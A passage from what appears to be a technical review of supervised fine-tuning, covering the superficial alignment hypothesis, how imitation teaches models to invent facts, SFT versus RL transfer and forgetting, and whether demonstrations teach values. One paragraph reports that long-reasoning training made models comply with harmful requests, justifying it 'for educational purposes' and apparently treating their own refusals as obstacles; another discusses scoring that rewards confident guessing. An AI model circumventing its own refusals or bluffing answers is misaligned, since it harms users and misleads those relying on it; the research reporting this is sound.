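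| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

Part of the drop in the second row may come from the form of the answers. The benchmark requires an exact match with a short answer, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that training on conversation conflicts with such tests. The gains in the last row may also come from form. The 6,000 training questions can contain few of the facts in the test, so they probably taught the models to answer briefly from what they already knew. A larger base model, by contrast, improved both the ratings and the accuracy.

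### Does more data add ability?

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with checkable answers instead of preferences. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on 100 to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multihop questions, which can only be answered by first answering another question. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8.

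They also trained Llama 3 8B on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then judged which model's answers were better, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*.

| Measure | School mathematics | Multihop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the LIMA-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
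| Judge preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that got 85% of the problems wrong. This makes the preference results in *LIMA* weaker evidence about anything beyond conversation.

To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the wrong answers of models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew to the full training set. So the claim that a few examples are enough holds for format but not for accuracy.

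The third claim, that SFT adds no new ability, is harder to refute this way. A model that goes from solving a problem in one attempt out of ten to five out of ten has become more reliable, but it could already solve the problem before training. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to replace the dispute over words with a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it.

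Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether SFT can add facts. They collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote a two-step question about each, such as "Who is the father of the most streamed artist of 2023?" They compared the base model with a copy that had first learned to answer multi-step questions about older facts. The table gives the accuracy on the two-step questions.

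| Model | No new facts | Fine-tuned on the events | Event given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Trained on multihop questions first | 27% | 55% | 71% |

They conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. Their results support this better for facts given in the prompt, where the gain doubled from 22 to 44 points. Fine-tuning on the events added 25 points to the base model and 28 to the model trained in reasoning, so most of the latter's lead was there before it learned any new facts. SFT taught both models facts that they could use in a new question, which contradicts the strictest reading of the hypothesis.

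### Long reasoning traces

The demonstrations in these experiments were short by current standards. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, all with correct answers. They then repeated the training with the reasoning removed, leaving only the step-by-step summary and the answer. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

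| Base model | Before training | Summaries only | Reasoning and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 13.3% | 47.7% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.7% | 5.0% | 16.7% |

The middle column fits the hypothesis, since well-presented solutions added little. In the last column, its distinction between form and ability does not hold, because writing out attempts, checking them and backtracking is a format that also gives the model more steps of computation and a chance to fix mistakes. Format alone is not enough, though, since weaker models given the same data tended to copy its length without gaining much accuracy.

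The experiment doesn't show where the ability came from. Recent base models may have learned to reason at length before SFT, as Olmo 3 did in midtraining. If so, the demonstrations would mainly make them do it every time.

The hypothesis still has supporters. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant perspective. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) defends a version of it for models that are later trained with RL. In its experiments with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, demonstrations that taught only the structure of a response prepared the model well enough for RL to improve its reasoning. The Olmo team's far larger dataset makes sense if much of the final accuracy has to come from SFT.

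### How imitation can teach invention

If most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, demonstrations will often contain facts that the model lacks. Leo Gao argued in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that training on such demonstrations teaches models to make things up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 lecture.

A demonstrator who knows a fact states it confidently. A model that hasn't learned the fact can't derive it from the prompt, but it can learn that questions of this kind get specific, confident answers. It then answers new questions of the same kind in a way that looks right, whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could have answered trains it to give that reply even when it could answer correctly.

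Suppose a model can recall the founding years of half of all companies, and for each of the others it assigns equal probability to 20 possible years. The demonstrator knows every founding year, so the demonstrations always give the correct one. For an unfamiliar company, the model minimises its expected loss by giving each of the 20 years a probability of 5%, which results in a loss of 3.00 nats. Moving half of the total probability to "I don't know" would raise the loss to 3.69 nats, so training drives the probability of "I don't know" towards zero.

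The table shows what a perfectly trained model would then do with 100 new questions, half of which it can answer. In the second row, the demonstrator says "I don't know" to half the questions, but not the same half that the model can't answer. In the third, the demonstrator declines exactly the questions that the model can't answer, and the model can distinguish those questions from the rest.

| Demonstrations | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
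|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Decline half, unrelated to the model's knowledge | 26.25 | 23.75 | 50 |
| Decline what the model doesn't know | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The second row shows why generic examples of modesty don't solve the problem. The model declines half the time whether or not it knows the answer, and half of the answers it gives are still guesses, nearly all of them wrong.

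Gao applies the argument to actions as well as facts. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely, because it copies how often the demonstrator uses one. He also points out that a developer who leaves necessary information out of the context gets no warning, because the model guesses confidently instead of asking for it.

### The model's own words as evidence

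Gao's argument has a short formal version. Let $h$ be something the demonstrator knew that the state $s$ does not contain. The best clone averages over what $h$ might have been:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\, \pi_E(a \mid s, h)$$

Sampling from this mixture is equivalent to guessing a value of $h$ and then acting as the demonstrator would have acted on seeing it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues examined what happens next in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). Suppose a demonstrator answers travellers' questions at a station. The demonstrator can see the departure board, but the transcripts do not include it. Trains leave equally often from platforms 1 and 2, and the demonstrator reads the board correctly 90% of the time. The clone has no board, so it writes "Platform 1" half the time. When the traveller asks how certain that is, the clone predicts what would follow "Platform 1" in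 a transcript. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the board shows platform 1 is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

This is correct if the demonstrator wrote the answer, because the demonstrator had looked at the board. But the clone chose the platform at random, so the true probability is still 0.5. The clone treats its own guess as evidence, and Ortega and colleagues call the result an auto-suggestive delusion.

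Their solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, in the sense used in the study of causality. Observing an action tells the model something about why the demonstrator chose it, while an action the model has set itself tells it nothing about the board:

$$P(h \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(h \mid s)$$

A model can learn the difference if a teacher who can see the board correctly continues the model's own text, much as in DAgger.

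This problem differs from compounding error because it affects even a clone that perfectly matches the demonstrator's distribution over transcripts. The guarantee on lost reward does not help, since whether an answer is right depends on the board as well as the transcript. More demonstrations can teach the clone a fixed fact, such as a company's founding year, but not the contents of a board that changes with every conversation.

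### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of these ideas in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and varied how many of the questions the model could already answer.

To find out what it knew, they asked the base model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded its most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, or 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was correct. Facts that the model got right fell into three groups:

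- Highly known facts, for which the most likely answer was always correct.
- Maybe known facts, for which it was sometimes correct.
- Weakly known facts, for which only some of the sampled answers were correct.

About 36% of the questions were unknown.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small share of the unknown ones. Up to then, removing the unknown examples barely changed the results. They lowered accuracy later, as the model memorised them. The table shows accuracy on new questions after training on a single kind of example.

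| Training examples | All questions, at the peak | All questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known questions, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After memorising unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Across all the mixtures, learning unknown examples equal to a tenth of the dataset lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, while learning as many known ones raised it by about 0.7. Unknown examples also did harm, though less, on types of question missing from the training data.

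The second row bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training on examples that the model was unsure of worked better than training on highly known facts, raising peak accuracy on other maybe known questions from 60.1% to 69.9%. If SFT taught only the format of an answer, highly known facts should have worked just as well. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge but that SFT affects how well a model can use it.

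These results support Gao and Schulman less directly than they seem to. In the main experiment every training example contains an answer, so the model guesses under all conditions. The difference is that it starts getting familiar questions wrong, which looks more like forgetting than a learned habit of guessing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also describes the effect as forgetting. In its replication, accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. The new facts may also interfere with the old ones. According to work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), models that have learned new facts assign more probability to the new answers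 even in unrelated contexts.

A 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues cite, provides more direct support. When the study's fine-tuned models were given unfamiliar questions, their responses resembled those paired with unfamiliar examples in the training data. A model fine-tuned on confident answers to such examples would respond confidently, and one fine-tuned on admissions of ignorance would respond with an admission of ignorance.

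### Matching demonstrations to the model

Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of new questions, but it got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. Training for longer had previously lowered accuracy, but it no longer did so after this change.

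This lowered correct answers from 43.0% to about 36% of all questions, and wrong answers from 57.0% to about 22%. The model withheld some answers that it would have got right, so it could only partly distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

Long responses need a finer approach than short ones, because a single paragraph may mix facts the base model knows with facts it doesn't. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compares several ways to restrict demonstrations to what the base model knows. One new method, Recall Rewrite, keeps a claim only if the base model can recall it consistently. Another has the base model write the response and checks it against outside evidence. In tests on Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, such methods reduced invented facts in biographies and other factual writing while mostly preserving general abilities. Recall Rewrite worked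 best, and it also made the models better at declining questions they could not answer. These results extend the case for matching demonstrations to the model's knowledge from one-line answers to longer text.

The remedy conflicts with the common practice of training on a stronger model's responses. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models because it trains the student to guess. Yet much of the progress in reasoning since then has come from such imitation. Their warning and this progress can be compatible if the stronger model's demonstrations contain mostly reasoning, since a student can often work out or check the next step of a solution from the preceding text, but can't work out a stranger's date of birth that way. A developer can therefore take mathematical demonstrations from a stronger model and, as Reflection did for Beam, factual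 answers from the model being trained.

### Other reasons to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models would still invent facts even with perfectly matched demonstrations. One cause is that some facts in the pretraining text follow no pattern and appear only once, so even a base model that fits its data well will make errors about them. If 20% of birthdays in the data appear only once, their analysis implies that the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

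The other cause is how developers measure success. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In the example of the founding years, the model that guesses scores 52.5 and the one that answers "I don't know" scores 50, so developers who choose between models by such scores will choose the one that guesses.

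Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.5$, each error loses one point. The model that guesses now scores 5, and the one that admits ignorance still scores 50.

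Their argument doesn't mean the knowledge mismatch is harmless, since the replication that removed unknown facts shows that the choice of SFT data can add errors that the base model did not make. But the argument does qualify Gao's hope that reinforcement learning would correct the problem. He reasoned that RL should make an overconfident model better calibrated because overconfidence lowers its reward. This is true only if a wrong answer gets less reward than "I don't know". A program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing, as the benchmarks do.

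## Transfer to new tasks, compared with reinforcement learning

SFT trains a model on someone else's answers, while RL trains it on answers the model found itself. Many researchers believe that skills learned through RL therefore carry over better to new tasks. The usual slogan, "SFT memorises, RL generalises", goes back to Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, and people now use it for three different claims:

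- **Variants of the trained task.** An RL-trained model copes better when the rules or the wording of its task change.
- **Other domains.** After training on mathematics, for example, an RL-trained model improves more at coding or science.
- **Retention.** An RL-trained model keeps more of the abilities it had before training.

A model trained on mathematics could get better at physics and worse at following instructions, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. None of these claims is about memorisation in the strict sense. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but their main evidence is how often models succeed when the rules change.

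### Changed rules

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads both text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine four card values into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It answers with compass directions like "northeast" in training and relative directions like "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

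The table gives results under the changed rules, as the percentage of card problems solved and the percentage of navigation steps that were correct.

| Task | At the start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score by 3 to 11 points, and SFT lowered every one. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is suspiciously large, since picking at random from the permitted answers would probably score higher. The model seems to have kept answering in compass directions.

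The two methods differed in more than their objective. The RL runs started from a model that had already been through SFT, which the team found necessary to stabilise the output format. During RL, a checking program responded to each attempt and the model could revise its answer.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and looked for its cause. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the correct move in 3,981 positions, always using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they renamed the commands to 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the prompt, the Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

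The team then gave the model the same renamed commands but scored the old words as correct. It succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles and was ignoring the instruction about what to write. A simple explanation is that the instruction was identical in every training example, so a model that ignored it could achieve as low a log loss as one that used it.

Lin, Sang and colleagues kept the same loss but changed the data in two ways. They varied the instructions, using random words as commands in each Sokoban example and several values for the face cards. They also replaced bare answers with written-out reasoning. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

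| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 86 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 98 | 40 | 89 |
| RL after a short round of SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 80 |

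Varied instructions almost entirely solved the problem with renamed commands. They did not help in the last column, which shows the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used. That test also required unfamiliar arithmetic, because training never included a number above 10, and written-out reasoning was what improved the results there. Training on fixed instructions therefore explains only part of the original result.

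The comparison with RL is less secure. The Llama model trained with RL reached only 43% on the version of Sokoban it was trained on, so it had not learned the task well enough to test transfer. The reasoning demonstrations also came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had already trained with RL on the same tasks. SFT could therefore copy skills that transfer, but from demonstrations that RL had helped produce.

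### From mathematics to other subjects

The best-known evidence on transfer to other domains comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team first compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained by RL transferred better. Because those models differed in many other ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, either by SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B or by RL with a reward for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy for three groups of four tests each, calculated from the individual scores.

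| Tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and spotting invented facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Nearly all of SFT's apparent transfer to the second group comes from its gain on one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. On the other three tests, SFT barely changed the average, from 36.6% to 37.5%, while RL raised it to 46.2%.

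The drop in the third group is harder to interpret. On HaluEval, where the model has to judge whether a text contains invented facts, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Each answer is yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in the expected form. That is a failure for a user, but it could happen without the model losing the knowledge needed to answer.

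Ren and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment and saw the same pattern after one epoch of training. When they continued to eight epochs, scores on several tests outside mathematics recovered from an initial fall and then passed the base model's level. They used the same base model and teacher as Huan and colleagues, but different problems and a different length of training. The two experiments had opposite results on three of the four tests below.

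| Test | Huan and colleagues, before and after SFT | Ren and colleagues, before and after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 → 21.9 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 42.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 → 2.3 | 54.7 → 72.8 |

The starting scores also differ, so the testing procedures must have differed. Longer training may therefore not explain all of the contrast. But SFT on mathematics alone can improve other subjects, and the log loss alone does not explain the poor results of 2025.

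Response length may help explain the dip. Early in training, responses became much longer and tried many unproductive approaches. Later they got shorter, and the correct ones contained more checking. The models seem to have learned to match the length of the demonstrations before they learned how to use the extra length.

Repeating examples helped even when the number of updates was fixed at 640. Eight passes over 2,500 examples led to 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 examples led to 46.8%. Kopiczko and colleagues also found a benefit from repetition. However, too much training can lower performance. Sixteen epochs at twice the usual learning rate, held constant throughout, reduced scores on most tests, including mathematics.

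### Which demonstrations transfer

Ren and colleagues also varied the demonstrations. One set replaced the original mathematics problems with Qwen3-32B's attempts at Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Another kept the problems but used solutions written by people, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in per cent.

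| Demonstrations | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with long reasoning | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, final steps only | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, solutions by people | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |

Training on the number game raised the science score by nearly nine points, although the game contains no science. It also raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 14.7% to 41.7%. The model probably transferred the procedure of trying something, checking it and going back. However, it became slightly worse at following instructions.

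The model in the last row was trained on the same problems and with the same loss as the one in the second row, yet all its scores fell below the base model's. Wu, Zhou and colleagues had used solutions from the same collection as the last row when they argued that SFT needed a different loss, so some of what they blamed on the objective may have come from the data.

Good demonstrations did not help every model. Trained on the same mathematics data, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters improved broadly, those with 8 and 4 billion improved less, and the one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. The smaller models also kept writing long responses to the end of training, which suggests that they had copied the demonstrations' verbosity but not their method. Parameter count does not fully explain the differences. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than the biggest Qwen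 model but started with much lower reasoning scores, and training on Countdown raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. It gained more on other tests, rising from 17.6% to 22.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 60.6% to 70.2% on HaluEval.

Safety got worse as reasoning improved. On a set of harmful requests, training on long reasoning made all three base models tested comply much more often, while training on the final steps alone had a much smaller effect. After long-reasoning SFT, a pattern-matching program found self-justification, such as the phrase "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens a tendency to look for ways around obstacles, and that the model then treats its own refusal as an obstacle. If they are right, the decline in safety is also a form of generalisation, though an unwanted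 one.

They also compared SFT with RL, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results on general abilities were mixed. They do not claim that SFT is better overall, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and RL's results depend heavily on its settings.

### Giving both methods the same number of samples

Most comparisons give SFT and RL the same number of problems, but in RL the model makes several attempts at each problem, while in SFT it usually sees one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that this gives RL far more text to learn from, with eight times as many samples in their set-up.

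They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve reasoning tests outside mathematics. The base model scored 33.8, and RL raised this to 43.8. The demonstrations for SFT came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger outside model, or from the model they had just trained by RL. The smaller datasets had one correct response per problem, and the larger ones had about 138,000 responses, matching the number of attempts during RL.

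| Source of the demonstrations | One response per problem | About 138,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 10% RL-trained model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With the larger datasets, SFT on the RL-trained model's responses matched RL. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, which Hou and colleagues present as evidence that SFT can generalise better. But the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, the mixture was the best of several, and the team trained each model only once. The scores were also nearly equal on a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

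The tie is also weak evidence about imitating an outside demonstrator, because about 124,000 of the 138,000 responses in the best mixture came from a model that RL had already improved. A developer would have to run RL first to obtain them. The first row of the table is the relevant test for a developer who has only a stronger teacher. In that test, SFT gained 2.9 points over the base model and RL gained 10, even though SFT used as many samples as RL.

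Hou and colleagues show that training with the log loss can transfer what one model learned through RL to another. A student trained on an RL model's text generalised no worse than that model, which is evidence that the objective itself doesn't force a model to memorise.

To match RL's attempts, the team included wrong responses in the SFT data, and 98,641 of the 138,264 responses (71%) ended in a wrong answer. RL uses a failed attempt to make similar responses less likely, whereas SFT makes them more likely, so matching the number of samples does not match what the model learns from each. SFT on the 39,623 correct responses alone came close to RL, and adding the wrong ones improved the result slightly. Hou and colleagues think the wrong responses still contain useful steps, as Kopiczko and colleagues also suggested.

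The format of the answers probably also affects these averages. After SFT on the small Qwen3-14B dataset, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. RL reached 45.7%. This test and a variant of it account for about 6.3 of the 8.9 points between RL and SFT in that comparison, and leaving both out reduces the gap to 3.0 points. Answer format may also explain why SFT on a dataset with only a tenth of its responses from the RL-trained model did so much better than SFT on one with none, since a small share of examples can teach a format.

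#### Rare methods and solvable problems

Hou and colleagues suggest that dataset size matters because larger datasets cover more solution methods. They had another model label the methods in the training responses and found 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. A few were very common, but most were rare and so more likely to be missing from a smaller dataset. When the team removed the rare methods from the training data, the number of MMLU-Pro questions that the model solved with such methods fell from 108 to 40. This is good evidence that SFT teaches rare methods when the data include them, but we can't tell from it how much they add to the overall score.

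The choice of problems mattered too, so size alone can't be the explanation. Restricting the small dataset to the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL improved general reasoning, even though it removed a third of the examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, narrows the gap by filtering the SFT data. According to Hou and colleagues, it attributes part of RL's advantage to an implicit focus on problems of medium difficulty. In RL, a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, whereas SFT trains it on their solutions too.

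### Forgetting

A model can learn a new skill and lose an old one in the same run, so retention needs separate evidence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL, and that forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' outputs on the new task. RL tended to stay closer to the base model because it trains on the model's own samples. The title refers to a preference for the solution nearest the base model among those that work.

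A short calculation shows how large the difference in distance can be. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, $C$ the set of correct responses to a problem, and $q$ the probability that the base model writes one of them. For any model $\pi$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid C)\big) - \log q \;\ge\; -\log q$$

The two sides are equal only when $\pi$ is the base model with its wrong responses removed and the rest scaled up in proportion.

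Suppose the base model solves a problem by factoring in 30% of its attempts, by substitution in 9.9% and by a geometric argument in 0.1%, and fails in the other 60%. The nearest model that always succeeds uses factoring 75% of the time and is 0.92 nats away from the base model. A perfect clone of a teacher who always uses the geometric argument also succeeds every time, but it is 6.91 nats away, more than seven times as far.

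SFT can also reach the nearer model. If the demonstrations are the base model's own correct responses, the nearer model minimises the log loss. How far SFT moves the model from the base therefore depends on where the demonstrations come from. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in a small image-classification experiment, where they could compute the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL.

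Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They attribute RL's better retention to its use of on-policy data rather than to other features of the algorithms, such as a penalty for drifting from the base model. They also found that the data need only be approximately on-policy, which takes less compute than generating new samples after every update.

Hou and colleagues' scores allow a rough check of the distance explanation. On five of their twelve tests, RL changed the base model's score by at most one point, so those tests mostly measure retention. Compared with the base model, the average over the five fell by 0.4 points after RL, 0.8 after SFT on the RL-trained model's responses, and 2.1 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's. Choosing the tests by RL's results favours RL, but it does not favour one SFT dataset over the other. The order of the losses fits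 the distance explanation, although the losses are small.

Other evidence fits less well. Huan and colleagues found that SFT changed their model's token probabilities more than RL did. They also reduced the model's internal activations to two main directions and measured how far they had moved. For the third group of tests, the shift was almost the same after SFT (38.2) as after RL (36.9). Yet SFT more than halved the average score and RL raised it, so this measure of distance does not explain the loss.

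The recovery that Ren and colleagues observed is also hard to explain by distance alone. Eight epochs should take a model further from its starting point than one, but the longer run restored the ability to follow instructions. They did not report distances, so the greater distance is an inference. The recovery suggests that some of what looks like forgetting after a short run is an unfinished change of format, which further training can complete. The longer run did not restore the safety that was lost.

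Lin, Sang and colleagues added penalties for moving away from the base model, either in its parameters or in its token probabilities. The penalties made SFT on answers more robust to renamed commands, but helped less than varying the instructions did, and sometimes lowered scores on the trained task.

### Objective, data or base model

The experiment by Hou and colleagues makes it possible to change one factor at a time. These are the effects on the average score outside mathematics:

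| Change | Kept the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from the RL-trained model instead of Qwen3-14B | SFT, about 138,000 responses | +7.0 |
| About 138,000 responses instead of one per problem | SFT, RL-trained model's responses | +5.0 |
| About 138,000 responses instead of one per problem | SFT, Qwen3-14B's responses | +1.8 |
| RL itself instead of SFT on the RL-trained model's responses | Number of responses | +0.1 |

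The evidence against the objective is the weakest. With suitable data, ordinary SFT did as well as RL or better on most of the changed rules that Lin, Sang and colleagues tested. The evidence that the source of the data matters is the strongest, for both transfer and retention, although differences in answer format probably inflate the seven-point gap. The amount of data matters mainly when the source is right. Ren and colleagues found that repeating examples can replace some additional data, but when Hou and colleagues held computation roughly constant, they got better transfer from more distinct responses than from repeated ones.

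The base model limits how well fine-tuning transfers. The same demonstrations that raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on GPQA-Diamond by 19 points did little or nothing for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. No experiment has varied all four factors together, so the relative sizes of their effects could change with another model or set of tests.

RL keeps one practical advantage: as it trains, it produces text close to the model's own. A developer who wants the same benefit from an outside teacher has to either have the teacher score text the student wrote, as on-policy distillation does, or keep only the student's successful attempts. With filtering, problems the student never solves contribute nothing to training.

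## Whether demonstrations teach values

Developers also use SFT to teach conduct. They hope that a model trained on examples of honest, careful behaviour will behave the same way in situations the examples don't cover. Teaching conduct is harder than teaching a skill, because a demonstration records what the demonstrator did but not why.

### Motives that fit the same actions

Suppose a shop fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 conversations in which its staff told customers about faults in the products. The staff may have valued honesty, or they may have wanted to avoid the cost of returns. If both motives called for the same answer in every conversation, the conversations fit both. The motives would call for different answers only in other cases, such as a fault that no customer would notice until the warranty had run out.

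The general argument has four steps:

1. The log loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the demonstrated tokens.
2. Several motives can lead to the same probabilities in every demonstrated state.
3. Models that act on these motives then have the same loss, however many such demonstrations there are.
4. What a model does in other states therefore depends on something else, chiefly its earlier training.

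A motive here is only a rule that predicts choices in new situations, and the argument assumes nothing about a model's inner life. For a learner that weighs two motives $m_1$ and $m_2$ by Bayes' rule, the odds after training are

$$\frac{P(m_1 \mid D)}{P(m_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)} \times \prod_i \frac{\pi_{m_1}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{m_2}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Where the motives agree, every factor in the product is 1, so if the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of honesty before the 10,000 conversations, they are still 4 to 1 afterwards. But if the motives conflict, so that a cost-cutter hides the fault with probability 0.99 and an honest person with probability 0.01, a single example of hiding it moves the odds to about 25 to 1 against honesty. Gradient descent doesn't compute this formula, but the demonstrations give it no more information than the formula uses.

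### Training on the reasons first

One remedy is to change what the model learns before it sees the demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage between pretraining and SFT in which they train the model on synthetic documents about its model spec. The spec is the developer's description of the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.

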